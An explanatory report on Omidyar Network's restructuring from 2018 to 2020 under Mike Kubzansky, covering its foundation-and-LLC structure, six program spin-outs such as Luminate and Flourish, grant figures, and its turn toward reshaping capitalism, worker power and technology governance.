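# Omidyar Network's restructuring of 2018 to 2020 and Mike Kubzansky's leadership

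## What was Omidyar Network before 2018, and how did Mike Kubzansky come to lead it?

Omidyar Network is a philanthropic investment firm that seeks social benefit both by making grants to nonprofits and by buying stakes in companies. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of the online marketplace eBay, and his wife Pam set it up in 2004. Between early 2018 and January 2020, the firm turned six of its programs into separate organizations. It focused its remaining work on the rules of the economy, the governance of technology, and pluralism, meaning trust and cooperation across racial, religious and political lines. Mike Kubzansky, a former management consultant, led the firm from the start of that change until spring 2026. Most of the record of these years comes from the firm itself, and its investing side was required to publish little.

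### A company beside a foundation

eBay went public in September 1998 and made Omidyar a billionaire overnight. He and Pam started a family foundation. In Harvard Business Review's *EBay's Founder on Innovating the Business Model of Social Change*, Omidyar recalled that for a few years they gave more or less at random, to whatever need moved them. He came to think of this as charity, a never-ending effort to relieve suffering, when what he wanted was to get at the causes. Scale bothered the couple too. By Omidyar Network's own account, eBay had let millions of people earn a living, while the foundation's grants reached tens of thousands at most. A further complaint, which appears in Babson Thought & Action's *A Profile of Omidyar Network*, was that nobody could trace a gift to its results the way an investor traces money to a profit.

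The obvious remedy was for the foundation to buy shares in promising companies, but US tax law makes that difficult. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity, usually funded by one donor or family. According to a legal analysis in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, such a foundation generally cannot hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, must pay out 5 percent of its assets each year, and cannot lobby. It also faces penalties for investments risky enough to endanger its charitable purpose. The law makes an exception for "program-related" investments, but only if making money is not a significant purpose, so investments in companies that Omidyar hoped would be both useful and profitable do not qualify.

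A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary business form, so none of these rules apply to it, but donors get no charitable deduction for the money they put into it. Omidyar called the extra taxes "a small price to pay" in remarks that the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan collected. So the couple paired an LLC that invests in companies with a foundation that makes grants and program-related investments, and put both under one name.

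The pairing was meant to let the firm pick a problem first and then the type of money. One example is Suyo, a company in Colombia that helps low-income urban families get legal title to their property. In 2012 Omidyar Network paid for Mercy Corps, an aid charity, to pilot a new method of formalizing property in Bolivia. Seven communities using the new method formalized their property three times faster, and 43 percent more cheaply, than 23 communities using the traditional one. The two men who had led the pilot then founded Suyo as a for-profit business, and Omidyar Network invested in it, expecting to get its capital back and perhaps nothing more.

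Omidyar Network's funding stayed fairly evenly split between nonprofits and companies as the sums grew. NextBillion's *Pierre Omidyar* (2007) put the first three years at $60 million for nonprofits and $45 million for companies. By November 2019 the totals were $839 million and $735 million. Outsiders can check the nonprofit figures much better than the company figures, because Omidyar Network's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2020), which PricewaterhouseCoopers audited, cover the foundation and not the LLC. The foundation awarded $92.6 million in grants in 2018 and ended that year with net assets of $481 million. It also held $54 million of investments linked to its mission, mostly direct stakes in private companies.

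The LLC could also pay for political work by funding 501(c)(4) groups, which are social welfare organizations that may lobby without limit. Beth Kanter, then the firm's head of advocacy and communications, acknowledged that the firm had to disclose the foundation's grants but not these payments. Kanter published a list of the 2019 recipients anyway, citing transparency.

Omidyar Network was also only one of the couple's organizations, which are collectively called The Omidyar Group. Before 2018 the group already included the Democracy Fund, which works on US elections and civic life, the news publisher First Look Media, Humanity United, which works on human trafficking and violent conflict, and HopeLab. Each ran separately, so Omidyar Network had models to follow when it later wanted to make its own programs independent. Inside Philanthropy's *How Is “Omidyarism” Faring in an Age of Splashy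 Tech Giving?* describes the Omidyars' habit of giving an organization stock, letting it sell the shares, and then leaving its leaders to run it. The foundation's accounts fit that description, since all $69.2 million of the contributions it recorded in 2018 were noncash.

### Sectors, and a scale for returns

Matt Bannick, a former eBay executive, became managing partner in 2007 and moved the firm from backing individual entrepreneurs toward trying to change whole sectors. In 2013 it reorganized around what it called initiatives, each with its own global team, its own strategy and its own theory of how change would come about. A biography of Kubzansky in Worth lists five:

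- Consumer Internet and Mobile, later renamed Emerging Tech
- Education
- Financial Inclusion
- Governance and Citizen Engagement
- Property Rights

According to the firm's own history, the list also included impact investing and field building, and work on digital identity came later. Impact investing seeks a social benefit as well as a financial return, and the firm wanted to promote the practice as well as engage in it. Having teams with their own staff, sector and strategy must have made the later separations easier.

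Dividing the firm by sector did not tell anyone when to accept a poor return. For that it had a grading system, which it published in 2016 as "Across the Returns Continuum". Paula Goldman, Kubzansky, Yasemin Saltuk and Bannick set it out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Impact investors had long argued over whether doing good costs money, and the four answered that it depends. Every investment or grant got a grade according to what the firm expected back:

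| Grade | Expected financial result |
|---|---|
| A1 | A commercial return, with commercial investors joining the deal |
| A2 | A commercial return, with no commercial investor willing to join |
| B1 | A positive return, though perhaps too small for the risk |
| B2 | The original capital back |
| C1 | A grant; the recipient should come to earn 80 to 100 percent of its costs |
| C2 | A grant; the recipient should earn 20 to 80 percent of its costs |
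| C3 | A grant; the recipient should earn 20 percent of its costs or less |

Dailyhunt, an Indian app that offers news and books in English and 11 Indian languages, was at the commercial end. The venture capital firm Matrix Partners India invested alongside Omidyar Network, and the expected profit was enough to justify the investment, provided the product benefited its users. The Open Government Partnership, which gets governments to commit to transparency and fighting corruption, was at the other end. Omidyar Network gave it grants because it has almost nothing to sell.

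Between those ends, the more return the firm gave up, the stronger the case had to be that the money would change a whole market. A company could do this by proving a new business model that others would copy, by building something that every firm in an industry needs, or by shifting government policy. The paper acknowledged that the method for deciding what counted as a commercial return was "fairly ad hoc" and that some B investments had done better financially than some A investments. It also warned that "market impact" could become an excuse for backing a bad business. The grades were much more useful for deciding whether to invest than for finding out afterwards whether the decision had been right.

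Bannick used this idea before the article appeared. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2012) recorded, he sorted investments into As, Bs and Cs, and said that microfinance institutions had begun as Cs and become As.

### The quarrel over microfinance

The firm's biggest early commitment was to microfinance, which provides small loans and other financial services to people too poor to interest a bank. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Big Promise of Small Loans*, nearly a third of the firm's grants and investments at one point went to microfinance. The Omidyars separately gave $100 million to Tufts University, Pierre's alma mater, on condition that its endowment invest the money in microfinance. Tufts Journal's *Tool for social good* quotes Omidyar as hoping the investment would show other large institutions that microfinance could be good business.

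Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi economist who founded Grameen Bank and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006, objected to lending to the poor for investors' profit. In October 2006 the *New Yorker* ran a long article by Connie Bruck about Yunus and the technology entrepreneurs who, according to its subtitle, were competing to provide the world's poor with credit. Omidyar was the entrepreneur who disagreed with Yunus, and people who thought Omidyar Network trusted markets too much often cited the dispute. Some called Omidyar a libertarian, and a few years later the writers Matthew Bishop and Michael Green presented him as a leading "philanthrocapitalist". According to Inside Philanthropy's *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019), many saw him as an example of neoliberal ideology, roughly the belief that markets should settle most questions, taking over philanthropy.

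The two camps differed less in their spending than in their arguments. In an early and rather sceptical piece about the hype around Omidyar's for-profit plans, the trade site MicroCapital noted a $4 million grant from him to Grameen Foundation USA, a nonprofit.

In his defense, Omidyar argued in an interview quoted in the World Bank's *Pierre Omidyar on microfinance, too* that charity did not have enough money to reach 500 million people, whereas private capital did but wanted a competitive return. This is a strong argument about how many people can get a loan, but it barely addresses the critics' worry about how a lender will treat its borrowers once it owes its shareholders a profit. In the 2012 conversation, Bannick acknowledged that microfinance had come under scrutiny but still called it the firm's biggest success, with about $100 million of the roughly $500 million invested up to then.

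The 2016 article conceded more to the critics than either man had. It acknowledged that a company chasing returns may raise its prices or drift toward richer customers, and it proposed investing only in businesses that cannot make money without serving the people they are meant for. It also admitted that the firm had once insisted on market-rate returns from all its companies, because it believed only big commercial enterprises could do good on a large scale, and that experience in poor countries had changed its mind. One example came from microfinance, the firm's favorite case of a market helping the poor. Lenders borrowed in dollars or euros and lent in local currencies, but few banks would insure them against the exchange risk, so in 2009 Omidyar Network and others had to set up a company called MFX to do it, for a deliberately modest return. The article still supported markets in general,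 and where one failed the poor, it recommended using patient capital to build a better one.

### Kubzansky's rise

Kubzansky, one of the four authors, had built his career around that remedy. After Brown University and an MBA at Northwestern, he worked at a telecommunications start-up, then spent six years at the World Bank Group, whose private-sector arm is the International Finance Corporation (IFC), and more than ten at the consultancy Monitor Group. RFK Human Rights' *Mike Kubzansky* also lists a period with the Massachusetts legislature. At Monitor, he co-founded and led the Inclusive Markets practice, which began in 2007 and studied businesses that serve poor customers in developing countries. His clients included companies, investors, aid agencies and foundations.

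Omidyar Network hired Kubzansky in May 2013 as vice president for intellectual capital, a new post (Omidyar Network, 2013). He sat on the investment committee, led the development of strategy, published what the firm had learned, and explored new fields it might fund. Aspen Institute's *Foundation Presidents Roundtable featuring Mike Kubzansky* mentions digital identity and the future of work among those fields, and describes him as interested in both what digital technology could offer people and how it could affect their privacy. He came to the top job as an insider who believed in market solutions, but his work had been to ask what the firm should do next.

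On March 14, 2018, Pierre Omidyar, who chaired the board, named Kubzansky managing partner, effective immediately. Bannick stepped down after 11 years and kept a seat on the board. By then the firm had committed more than $1.2 billion to over 600 companies and nonprofits.

Kubzansky ran the firm from March 2018, first as managing partner and later as chief executive. Later biographies, including the Aspen Institute's from 2022, say that he became chief executive that March, but Inside Philanthropy was still using "managing partner" in February 2019. The earliest dated use of the newer title is in Bade (2019), *Omidyar Network CEO Opens up About VC-Influenced Philanthropy*, an interview for the technology site TechCrunch published by November 5 of that year. The title therefore seems to have changed between those two dates, though no announcement has surfaced.

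On the day it appointed Kubzansky, Omidyar Network tasked him with continuing early-stage investing and grantmaking in its sectors, launching several existing initiatives as autonomous organizations, and generating and sharing new ideas (Omidyar Network, 2018).

The second task shows that the plan to let programs go came before the review that produced the firm's new strategy. The plan was in the March 2018 announcement, while the firm's first strategic review in ten years began only after Kubzansky had taken over, according to Inside Philanthropy. The firm's later history suggests that the spin-outs followed from a new view of the world, shaped by rising inequality, threats to democracy and increasingly pervasive technology, but the announcement mentions none of these. It is less clear whose plan it was. Bannick had built most of the initiatives in question, Kubzansky had been leading strategy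 work for almost five years, and Omidyar chaired the board. The announcement did not name the initiatives or say how many would leave, so some of the eventual six may have been added later.

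## Which programs became separate organizations, and how independent were they?

At least two of the six departures were under way before Kubzansky took over in March 2018. Kubzansky wrote in an October 2018 post, *How is Omidyar Network Evolving to Meet Today's Challenges?*, that the firm's US emerging technology team had become Spero Ventures that February. The charity that became Luminate, which the governance and citizen engagement team moved into, dates from December 21, 2017, according to Luminate's *Financial Statements December 31, 2019 and 2018*. So the idea of spinning off programs almost certainly predates Kubzansky's leadership.

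The October post suggests that the firm had not yet decided which teams would leave. Kubzansky announced that more teams would leave in the coming year but promised that the firm would continue its work in education and financial inclusion. The financial inclusion team left five months later, and the education team left in January 2020.

Accounts of the dates differ. In *Omidyar Network Spins Off Education Portfolio Into Independent Investment Firm*, an article for the education technology site EdSurge, Millward (2020) put Spero's departure in March 2018 and Luminate's nine months later, in December. Kubzansky also counted from March 2018 in his retrospective *Charting a Course For More Inclusive and Equitable Societies*. Kubzansky's October 2018 post is the better guide, because he wrote it within months of Spero's departure and on the day Luminate announced itself. Luminate was certainly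 using its name before December, since it presented a charter on digital democracy at the Paris Peace Forum in November.

| Organization | Field | Separated | Leaders at launch | Existing portfolio | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spero Ventures | Emerging technology, US | February 2018 | – | – | – |
| Luminate | Governance and citizen engagement | October 2018 | Stephen King | $306 million committed over ten years to about 230 organizations | About $60 million expected in 2019 |
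| Flourish | Financial inclusion | March 2019 | Tilman Ehrbeck, Arjuna Costa, Emmalyn Shaw | $200 million in more than 40 firms | $300 million over five years |
| Omidyar Network India | Several sectors in India | 2019 | – | – | – |
| PlaceFund, later PLACE | Property rights, land use and climate | January 2020 | – | – | – |
| Imaginable Futures | Education | January 2020 | Amy Klement | $200 million in about 100 organizations | $150 million over four years, operating costs included |

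Dashes mark details that neither Kubzansky nor Millward gave. The portfolio figures measure different things. Most of Luminate's $306 million had gone out as grants, which would not be repaid, while Flourish inherited company stakes that it could later sell.

Spread evenly over the years, the new money gave Flourish $60 million a year to invest and Imaginable Futures $37.5 million a year for everything, including salaries. With Luminate's $60 million, the three had nearly $160 million a year. Omidyar Network's foundation awarded $106.5 million in grants in 2019 and about $31 million in 2022, when all six programs had separated. The comparison is rough because Flourish mostly buys shares and the grant totals exclude any shares Omidyar Network's LLC bought.

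### The reasons they gave

In an October 2018 post, Kubzansky presented the separations as recognition of the teams' success and of the continued need for their work. He also argued that the firm must "focus beyond the symptoms". By January 2020, in a post that Millward quoted, he had added that the "planned spin-outs" would let the former initiatives act nimbly and free the parent to move "more upstream", toward the problems of whole systems. Separation let Omidyar Network change direction without shutting down programs it still thought were doing good.

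The new leaders talked more about their own fields. Ehrbeck told American Banker that Pierre Omidyar had seen the financial inclusion team's momentum and "wanted us to double down". Ehrbeck also hoped that a smaller firm would take risks and move quickly, more like the entrepreneurs it backed. King, in an interview with the philanthropy magazine Alliance, traced Luminate's separation to 2016. His team had developed during the years of the Arab Spring, when it seemed plausible that technology would free people and open up governments. After Brexit, the election of Donald Trump and the rise of authoritarian leaders, the board, including Omidyar, concluded that the work needed its own organization. King also wanted to tailor support to each grantee and to speak out more.

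None of this strictly required a new organization. The Omidyars could have given an internal team more money and quicker approvals. King's wish for a more assertive public voice is probably the best argument for a separate name, because a group that campaigns against governments and technology companies can embarrass colleagues who need to work with them.

### Luminate

Luminate published its first four-year plan in January 2019. In a sponsored interview, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Luminate* (2019), King said the organization would keep giving grants for general running costs and investing in some companies. It would also do more of its own advocacy, pay for lawsuits that might set precedents, and fund documentaries with the Sundance Institute. Its grantees included amaBhungane, a team of South African investigative journalists, and Privacy International, a British group that opposes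 unlawful surveillance. Company shares made up about 15 percent of the portfolio.

Luminate took its own name long before its finances were separate from Omidyar Network's. The Pierre M. Omidyar Trust, through which the founder funds his foundations, gave Luminate's new charity $50.9 million in securities in 2018 and $7.2 million in 2019. But the charity awarded only $770,000 in grants in 2019, when King expected $60 million to go out. Most of the rest presumably came from Omidyar Network's foundation, which still held the governance team's grants. According to Omidyar Network's *Consolidated Financial Statements December 31, 2019 and 2018* (2020), the foundation did not transfer them until January 1, 2020, when it handed over $8.9 million in grants payable, $21.8 million in conditional commitments and $4.0 million in investments. One likely cause of the delay is that the tax authorities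 did not confirm Luminate's charitable status until May 2019.

Luminate then became a large funder in its own right, but has since shrunk. A draft of its 2020 *Return of Private Foundation* shows that it received $52.8 million and paid out $49.0 million in grants. In 2022 it received $35.2 million and paid out $34.3 million. In 2023 it reported no contributions and paid $28.5 million in grants from its remaining funds. *Luminate Foundation Inc*, compiled by the grants database Grantable, shows that the foundation gave $22.5 million in 2024 and ended the year with $11.0 million, enough for about six months at that pace. Unless the Omidyars now fund Luminate's work through another body, they will have to add money or the foundation will have to cut back sharply.

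Luminate's focus has also narrowed. The Omidyar Group's *Luminate* describes it as a global foundation focused on Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its work on artificial intelligence grew out of its older data and digital rights program. Siviq, a site that compiles tax filings, lists a 2024 grant to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works to make data and AI serve society. Luminate also funded Data & Society, a US institute that studies the social effects of technology, that year, according to Impala's *Luminate Foundation Inc*.

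### Flourish

Flourish began with 18 staff and a $200 million portfolio, the trade site Finextra reported in *Omidyar Network spins out financial inclusion fintech investment arm with $300m pot*. Its best-known holding was Chime, which offers Americans a checking account without overdraft charges and had just reached a valuation of $1.5 billion. Another was Propel, whose app shows food stamp recipients their remaining balance. Ehrbeck said the app helped families make their benefits last two or three days longer each month.

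Of the three large spin-outs, Flourish stayed closest to the old Omidyar Network. Ehrbeck believed that nobody can subsidize everyday financial services on the scale that poor people need, so the companies providing them have to make money. Omidyar had said much the same in his dispute with Muhammad Yunus over microfinance. Flourish tests for social benefit by asking each company how much it saves its customers, but it also looks for profit, which it treats as partial evidence that customers are getting something of value.

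Flourish's fund had grown from $500 million of old and new money at launch to $850 million under management by the time Kabir Kumar, a partner, appeared on *RegFi Episode 43*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick. Kumar did not explain how much of the increase came from further gifts and how much from the rising value of its companies. Flourish also funds research and policy groups, such as FinRegLab, which it helped to start, though Kumar stressed that these sums are very small compared with the fund.

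Flourish is interested in AI mainly as an investor. Kumar expected AI to transform lending and regulatory compliance, and worried that generative models would let criminals commit fraud on a new scale. Flourish responded in part by backing Spade, a company that adds detail to card transactions within milliseconds so that banks can spot fraud. Flourish did not plan to invest in large general-purpose models.

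### Imaginable Futures

The education team took the opposite course and moved away from the methods it had inherited. Since 2009 it had put $200 million into groups such as Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons, and Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools. It had also backed some disappointments. AltSchool, a chain of high-technology private schools, shrank drastically, and the office company WeWork bought the training start-up MissionU in a deal that let its investors down. (Omidyar Network has also supported EdSurge, where Millward reported this.)

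When Imaginable Futures launched in 2020, it promised to keep the old mix of grants and investments, and to support both entrepreneurs and public-sector reformers. In a later statement, written during the pandemic, it kept that mix but changed its priorities. It had treated social entrepreneurs and innovation as its main means of change, but after more than a year of consulting teachers, students and officials, it concluded that education systems themselves were reproducing inequality. It said it would concentrate on Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States. In Africa, it broadened its work from affordable private schools to childcare and learning outside the classroom. In Brazil, where it had mostly backed education technology, it made racial equity central to its work. In the United States, it would support early childhood care and the nearly 20 million students who, by its count,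 are raising children.

The change lasted. Three years after the split, Devex's *Imaginable Futures charts new path after split from Omidyar Network* reported that the organization was working more closely with grassroots advocacy groups and researchers from poorer countries, though it still funded education technology. Its charitable foundation spent $22.7 million in 2024 and took in $25.6 million, according to Siviq. Investment returns on its $52 million in assets could hardly account for that much income, so the Omidyars have probably kept giving beyond the four years they first promised.

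### India closes

Omidyar Network India is the only one of the six known to have announced that it would close. It invested largely in companies serving what it called the "Next Half Billion", Indians coming online for the first time through their phones. In December 2023 it stopped making new investments and said it would leave the country by the end of 2024. By then it had invested more than $500 million in over 80 start-ups, according to ImpactAlpha's *Omidyar Network India to shut down*.

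The organization said it had achieved its main aim because Indian investors and philanthropists were now putting far more money into the same fields. *Impact fund Omidyar Network to exit India* (Paul, 2023) also reported that it cited changed economic conditions. Both reasons are plausible, and an investor that set out to draw others into a market should leave at some point. But the statement that Entrackr printed, that "it has been decided" after months of deliberation that the organization would leave, did not identify who made the decision.

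Less is known about Spero and PLACE. Kubzansky wrote in 2020 that all six spin-outs were continuing their work, and no announcement of Spero or PLACE closing has surfaced since.

### One family, several boards

In the 2020 post, Kubzansky called all six "independent entities", which is a fair description of everyday matters. Each had its own name, leadership and strategy. Millward reported that Imaginable Futures would have its own board within The Omidyar Group. The best evidence of real independence is how much the three large ones diverged. Imaginable Futures became more doubtful about market solutions while Flourish still believed in them, which would have been awkward for two teams under one strategy.

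The founders do not appear to manage these organizations closely. Pierre Omidyar spent an average of 0.09 hours a week, or about five minutes, chairing Luminate's foundation, according to figures Intellispect took from tax filings. Omidyar Network's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 lists 0.12 hours a week for Pam Omidyar as a director of its foundation. These figures are estimates and cover only the charities.

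The boards still overlap. Patricia Christen and Jeffrey Alvord have sat on the boards of both Luminate's foundation and Omidyar Network's. Akarinohon's *Omidyar Network*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, identifies the two as managing directors of The Omidyar Group. Pam Omidyar is a director of both the Imaginable Futures foundation and Omidyar Network's. Imaginable Futures also gave the same street address and suite number in Redwood City, California, as its former parent.

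The new organizations were least independent in their funding. Ehrbeck said that Pam and Pierre Omidyar were Flourish's only funders. He considered this an advantage because Flourish is an "evergreen" fund, with no fixed date by which it must sell its holdings and repay investors. It can wait for companies that grow slowly in poor countries, and if its companies do well, it can fund itself from the proceeds. A grantmaker has no such income. The Trust restricted its early gifts to Luminate to the following year's operations, so Luminate had a four-year plan but money for only one year at a time. If the family lost interest, Luminate would have to find another donor or close.

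Kubzansky described the spin-outs better in 2018, when he said they were joining the firm's "sister organizations", all funded by the Omidyars. They can choose their own grants and investments, and largely their own strategies, but their budgets depend on the couple.

### What remained

Omidyar Network's foundation shrank sharply. The table's figures for 2017 and 2022 come from its tax filings, *Return of Private Foundation* (2020) and *Return of Private Foundation* (2025) respectively. Figures for the other years come from its audited accounts, the latest being *Financial Statements December 31, 2025 and 2024* (2026).

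| Year | Assets at year end | Grants awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $545.2 million | $83.9 million |
| 2018 | $493.5 million | $92.6 million |
| 2019 | $490.9 million | $106.5 million |
| 2022 | $367.6 million | $31.3 million |
| 2024 | $382.5 million | $37.7 million |
| 2025 | $412.8 million | $23.5 million |

Grantmaking fell much further than assets did. The foundation's total expenses, most of which are grants, fell from $107.7 million in 2019 to $74.7 million in 2020 and $52.6 million in 2021, according to Siviq's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc*. Part of the decline came from programs leaving, but the amount awarded in 2025 was low even for the smaller organization. The foundation earned $56.6 million on its investments that year, more than twice what it gave away. The 5 percent payout rule required it to distribute roughly $20 million, so its giving was not far above the legal minimum.

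The family's charitable work looks more like one budget divided among several organizations than an expansion. In 2024, Omidyar Network's foundation paid out $38.1 million in grants, Luminate paid out $22.5 million, and the Imaginable Futures foundation spent $22.7 million. The total, about $83 million, was close to the $85.7 million that Omidyar Network's foundation alone paid out in 2017, and was worth less after inflation. Giving was higher in between, with Luminate's grants and the expenses of Omidyar Network's foundation totaling more than $120 million in 2020.

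All these figures exclude the LLC, so a fall in the foundation's grants does not prove that the whole firm shrank by as much.

The foundation's accounts include some of Flourish's work as well as Omidyar Network's. In 2025, both organizations' services companies were still providing staff and program support to the foundation, which classed spending on both companies' initiatives as program work. Some of the foundation's $23.5 million in grants that year may therefore have been Flourish's, in which case Omidyar Network's own grants totaled less than that.

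## What did Omidyar Network decide to work on instead?

In the October 2018 post that announced the new direction, Kubzansky wrote that Omidyar Network had backed businesses and technologies that could improve people's lives and spread through the market. By its own count, these had reached more than 1.2 billion people. But he argued that helping individuals and firms is not enough when the system around them is failing. He quoted Amit Bouri, who leads the GIIN, a network of impact investors, as saying that a successful impact investing market "doesn't mean anything" in a broader system that has failed. Kubzansky concluded that a funder should address the causes, which he saw in the "rules of the game," meaning the institutions, assumptions and social contract that underlie a society.

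As evidence, he wrote that the 2008 recession had worsened inequality and left ordinary workers with stagnant wages and little security. He also pointed to recent elections around the world, which had revealed xenophobia and distrust, and to technology companies, which had turned private data into a product and changed people's behavior in ways that nobody intended. The post did not name any election, but four months later Kubzansky told Inside Philanthropy that the 2016 US election had been "a wake-up call" about threats to democratic institutions. He also said that Pierre Omidyar had taken part in the strategic review but stayed out of decisions on individual grants.

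The post makes a better case that something had gone wrong than that a funder could fix it. Kubzansky did not ask whether the firm's own enthusiasm for markets and technology had contributed to the problem. He came closest when he wrote that the forces behind its early work could do harm if they "operate unchecked". He kept making grants and investments, and added a unit for research, forecasting and advocacy.

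### From four areas to three

Kubzansky listed four areas of work in 2018. The list had changed by November 2019, when Bade interviewed him, and again by September 2020.

| October 2018 | November 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reimagining capitalism | Reimagining capitalism | The economy |
| Beneficial technology | Beneficial technology | Technology |
| Pluralism | – | Pluralism |
| Individual capabilities | Expanding human capability | – |
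| – | Discovering emergent issues | – |

Individual capabilities, the fourth area of 2018, probably went with the education team when it left in January 2020. The firm does not seem to have explained the change, but the 2018 post described the team's work as "fostering individuals' capabilities", and the area disappeared from the list at some point in the ten months around the team's departure. Kubzansky had introduced it as perhaps the most important of the four, but it fitted worst with his argument because it was about helping individuals.

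Pluralism may have been part of "emergent issues" in 2019, since Kubzansky said that February that the firm was still working out what to do about it. The term's meaning also changed. In 2018 he wrote of "cultural discomfort" with a fast-changing society and hoped to bring different communities into respectful dialogue. In his September 2020 post, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, he put much more weight on fighting racism and reported $500,000 in gifts to racial justice organizations. By May 2021 the firm's home page also listed its technology program under a new name, "Responsible Technology".

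### The case against the old capitalism

*Our Call to Reimagine Capitalism in America*, a paper from September 2020, is the fullest statement of the economic program. In the accompanying release, Omidyar Network (2020) blamed capitalism "in its current form" for record income inequality, racial gaps in wealth and wages, sluggish productivity and declining innovation. Its central claim was that no market is naturally free. People build markets out of laws, norms and political power, so they can build them differently.

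The firm's model of change has three parts, which it calls ideas, rules and power. *Reimagining Capitalism Series*, a set of posts by Stienon, an analyst at the firm, tells a history that shows how they fit together. In the 1970s, Americans began to put individual liberty above their other values and came to see free markets as the best way to secure it. This idea was followed by rules that lowered taxes, lightened regulation and weakened unions. The rules gave more power to large companies and wealthy people, who could then use campaign money and lobbying to protect the rules. Stienon thought the result had been bad even for markets, because companies could profit from monopoly instead of making better products. On this view, a funder who changes one part and ignores the others will probably see the change undone.

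The paper set out five "pillars" for a better economy:

1. New ideas, shared values and inalienable rights. Stienon wanted Americans to judge their economy by dignity, security, justice and sustainability as well as by growth.
2. An explicitly anti-racist and inclusive economy. According to Schwartz, in *EBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic investment group calls for a new version*, a CNBC article, the firm wanted to address racial barriers that it believed were embedded in American society.
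3. Counterweights to economic power. Unions, grassroots groups and limits on monopoly would keep the richest from writing the rules for themselves. Omidyar Network endorsed the PRO Act of 2021, a bill to expand the right to organize and bargain collectively.
4. A new balance between markets, government and communities. Omidyar Network compared them to the legs of a stool, each of which keeps the others from abusing their power. Government can break up a monopoly, for example, and communities can vote out a government. The United States, it argued, had put nearly all its weight on markets.
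5. Resilience. The economy should be able to absorb shocks such as pandemics and climate change, with social insurance for people who lose their incomes.

The fifth is more a goal than a program, since Omidyar Network described all its economic work as ultimately meant to increase resilience. Schwartz quoted the paper's warning that the pillars "are not specific policy proposals". This makes them easy to accept, since few people would oppose a more resilient economy. The firm took more contestable positions in its papers on particular subjects and in the campaigns it funded.

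### Worker power

The firm started the program around early 2019 with a $20 million commitment, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Makeover for Capitalism* (2020). In May 2020 it announced $35 million over three years, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Omidyar Network Commits $35 Million to Give Struggling Workers More Power* (2020) reported was for workers. But four months later, Omidyar Network described $35 million for 2019 to 2021 as the budget for the whole capitalism program, which also covered economic ideas, financial reform, corporate governance and grassroots groups. The later description is almost certainly right, because a later Omidyar Network review put the first two years of spending on worker power at only $8 million.

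Omidyar Network's *Our Vision for the Future of Workers and Work*, published with the May announcement, defines worker power as the ability of people acting together to influence the terms of their work. The firm supported better benefits, retraining and higher minimum wages but thought these would last longer if workers had the power to defend them. It favored bargaining across a whole industry, so that delivery drivers, for example, could negotiate together instead of company by company. It also wanted better data on job quality and a say for workers in how companies are governed.

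Union membership had fallen from 20 percent of US workers in 1983 to 11 percent in 2017, so the firm also looked for new kinds of worker organization. Unions can pay for themselves through dues, but most other worker groups depend on donors. Omidyar Network hoped some could earn money from software, job training or benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. In 2021 the firm and an outside evaluator, the Center for Evaluation Innovation, held 41 conversations with grantees, unions and others. Participants warned against pursuing new organizing models, which had made little progress. Their most consistent advice was to do less on federal policy, where other funders were already spending heavily and the Senate filibuster made it hard to pass laws. The firm shifted toward state and local campaigns and promised another $16 million over four years.

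### Ballots and lobbying

Omidyar Network had already backed one state campaign, in Maine in 2018, which lost badly. Question 1 would have given free home care to people over 65 and people with disabilities, whatever their income, and paid for it with a 3.8 percent tax on income above $128,400. Kubzansky was interested in the care workers' pay and careers, and the measure required providers to spend at least 77 percent of the money on worker costs. Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 1, Payroll and Non-Wage Income Taxes for Home Care Program* lists Omidyar as the third-largest donor in support, with $250,000 of the $2.2 million raised. The Intercept (2018), which the Omidyars also funded, disclosed Omidyar Network's support in its coverage.

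An August poll found 51 percent in favor and 34 percent against. In November the measure lost, 63 percent to 37, although its supporters outspent its opponents, about $2.0 million to $1.4 million.

This was the first ballot initiative the firm had backed, and its move into political campaigns was the clearest break with its past. In 2020 the firm supported a measure to let Illinois tax its richest 3 percent at higher rates, which also failed. In Massachusetts it gave to campaigns over gig workers' rights and over a higher tax on incomes above $1 million. Voters approved the tax in November 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Philanthropy Remake Capitalism?* (2022) put the firm's political spending by then at $3.5 million, compared with $93 million committed to the capitalism program as a whole.

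The firm's LLC made this possible. During the pandemic, the firm also set up a fund for 501(c)(4) groups. Omidyar Network's *Omidyar Announces Economic Response Advocacy Fund Investment in 18 Advocacy Organizations* reports payments totaling $1.5 million, an average of about $83,000 per group. In September 2020, the firm began listing its grants and investments on its website with their amounts, including 501(c)(4) grants and stakes in companies.

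### An alternative to neoliberalism

The most ambitious part of the program was an attempt to change how economists, officials and the public think about the economy. It grew out of talks that Larry Kramer, president of the Hewlett Foundation, began with a small group of funders around 2018. Kramer believed that conservative donors had made free-market economics dominant by funding Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman and their followers over several decades, and that other donors could do the same for its successor. Kubzansky joined the talks and described the aim as a "post-neoliberal" way of thinking.

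Hewlett and Omidyar Network brought foundation heads, wealthy donors and nonprofit leaders together in 2019. In February 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the two funders announced more than $40 million to help set up research centers at five institutions, including Howard University, MIT and Harvard's Kennedy School. Omidyar Network also tried to reach people who do not read policy papers. It gave *Teen Vogue* $60,000 for a contest on a more inclusive future, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Teen Vogue, Podcasts, Photo Essays* (2022). With Ford and Hewlett, it gave about $700,000 to CORE, a group of researchers whose free introductory economics textbook challenges neoliberal assumptions. CORE estimated that 125,000 students a year were using its materials.

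### From ethics toolkits to antitrust

The technology program began before Kubzansky took over. In August 2018, WIRED's *Silicon Valley Writes a Playbook to Help Avert Ethical Disasters* described the firm's Tech and Society Solutions Lab as a year old. Paula Goldman, a co-author of the firm's 2016 paper on investment returns, led the Lab. It tried to help technologists foresee and prevent harm from their products, assuming that many would act differently if they considered that harm early enough.

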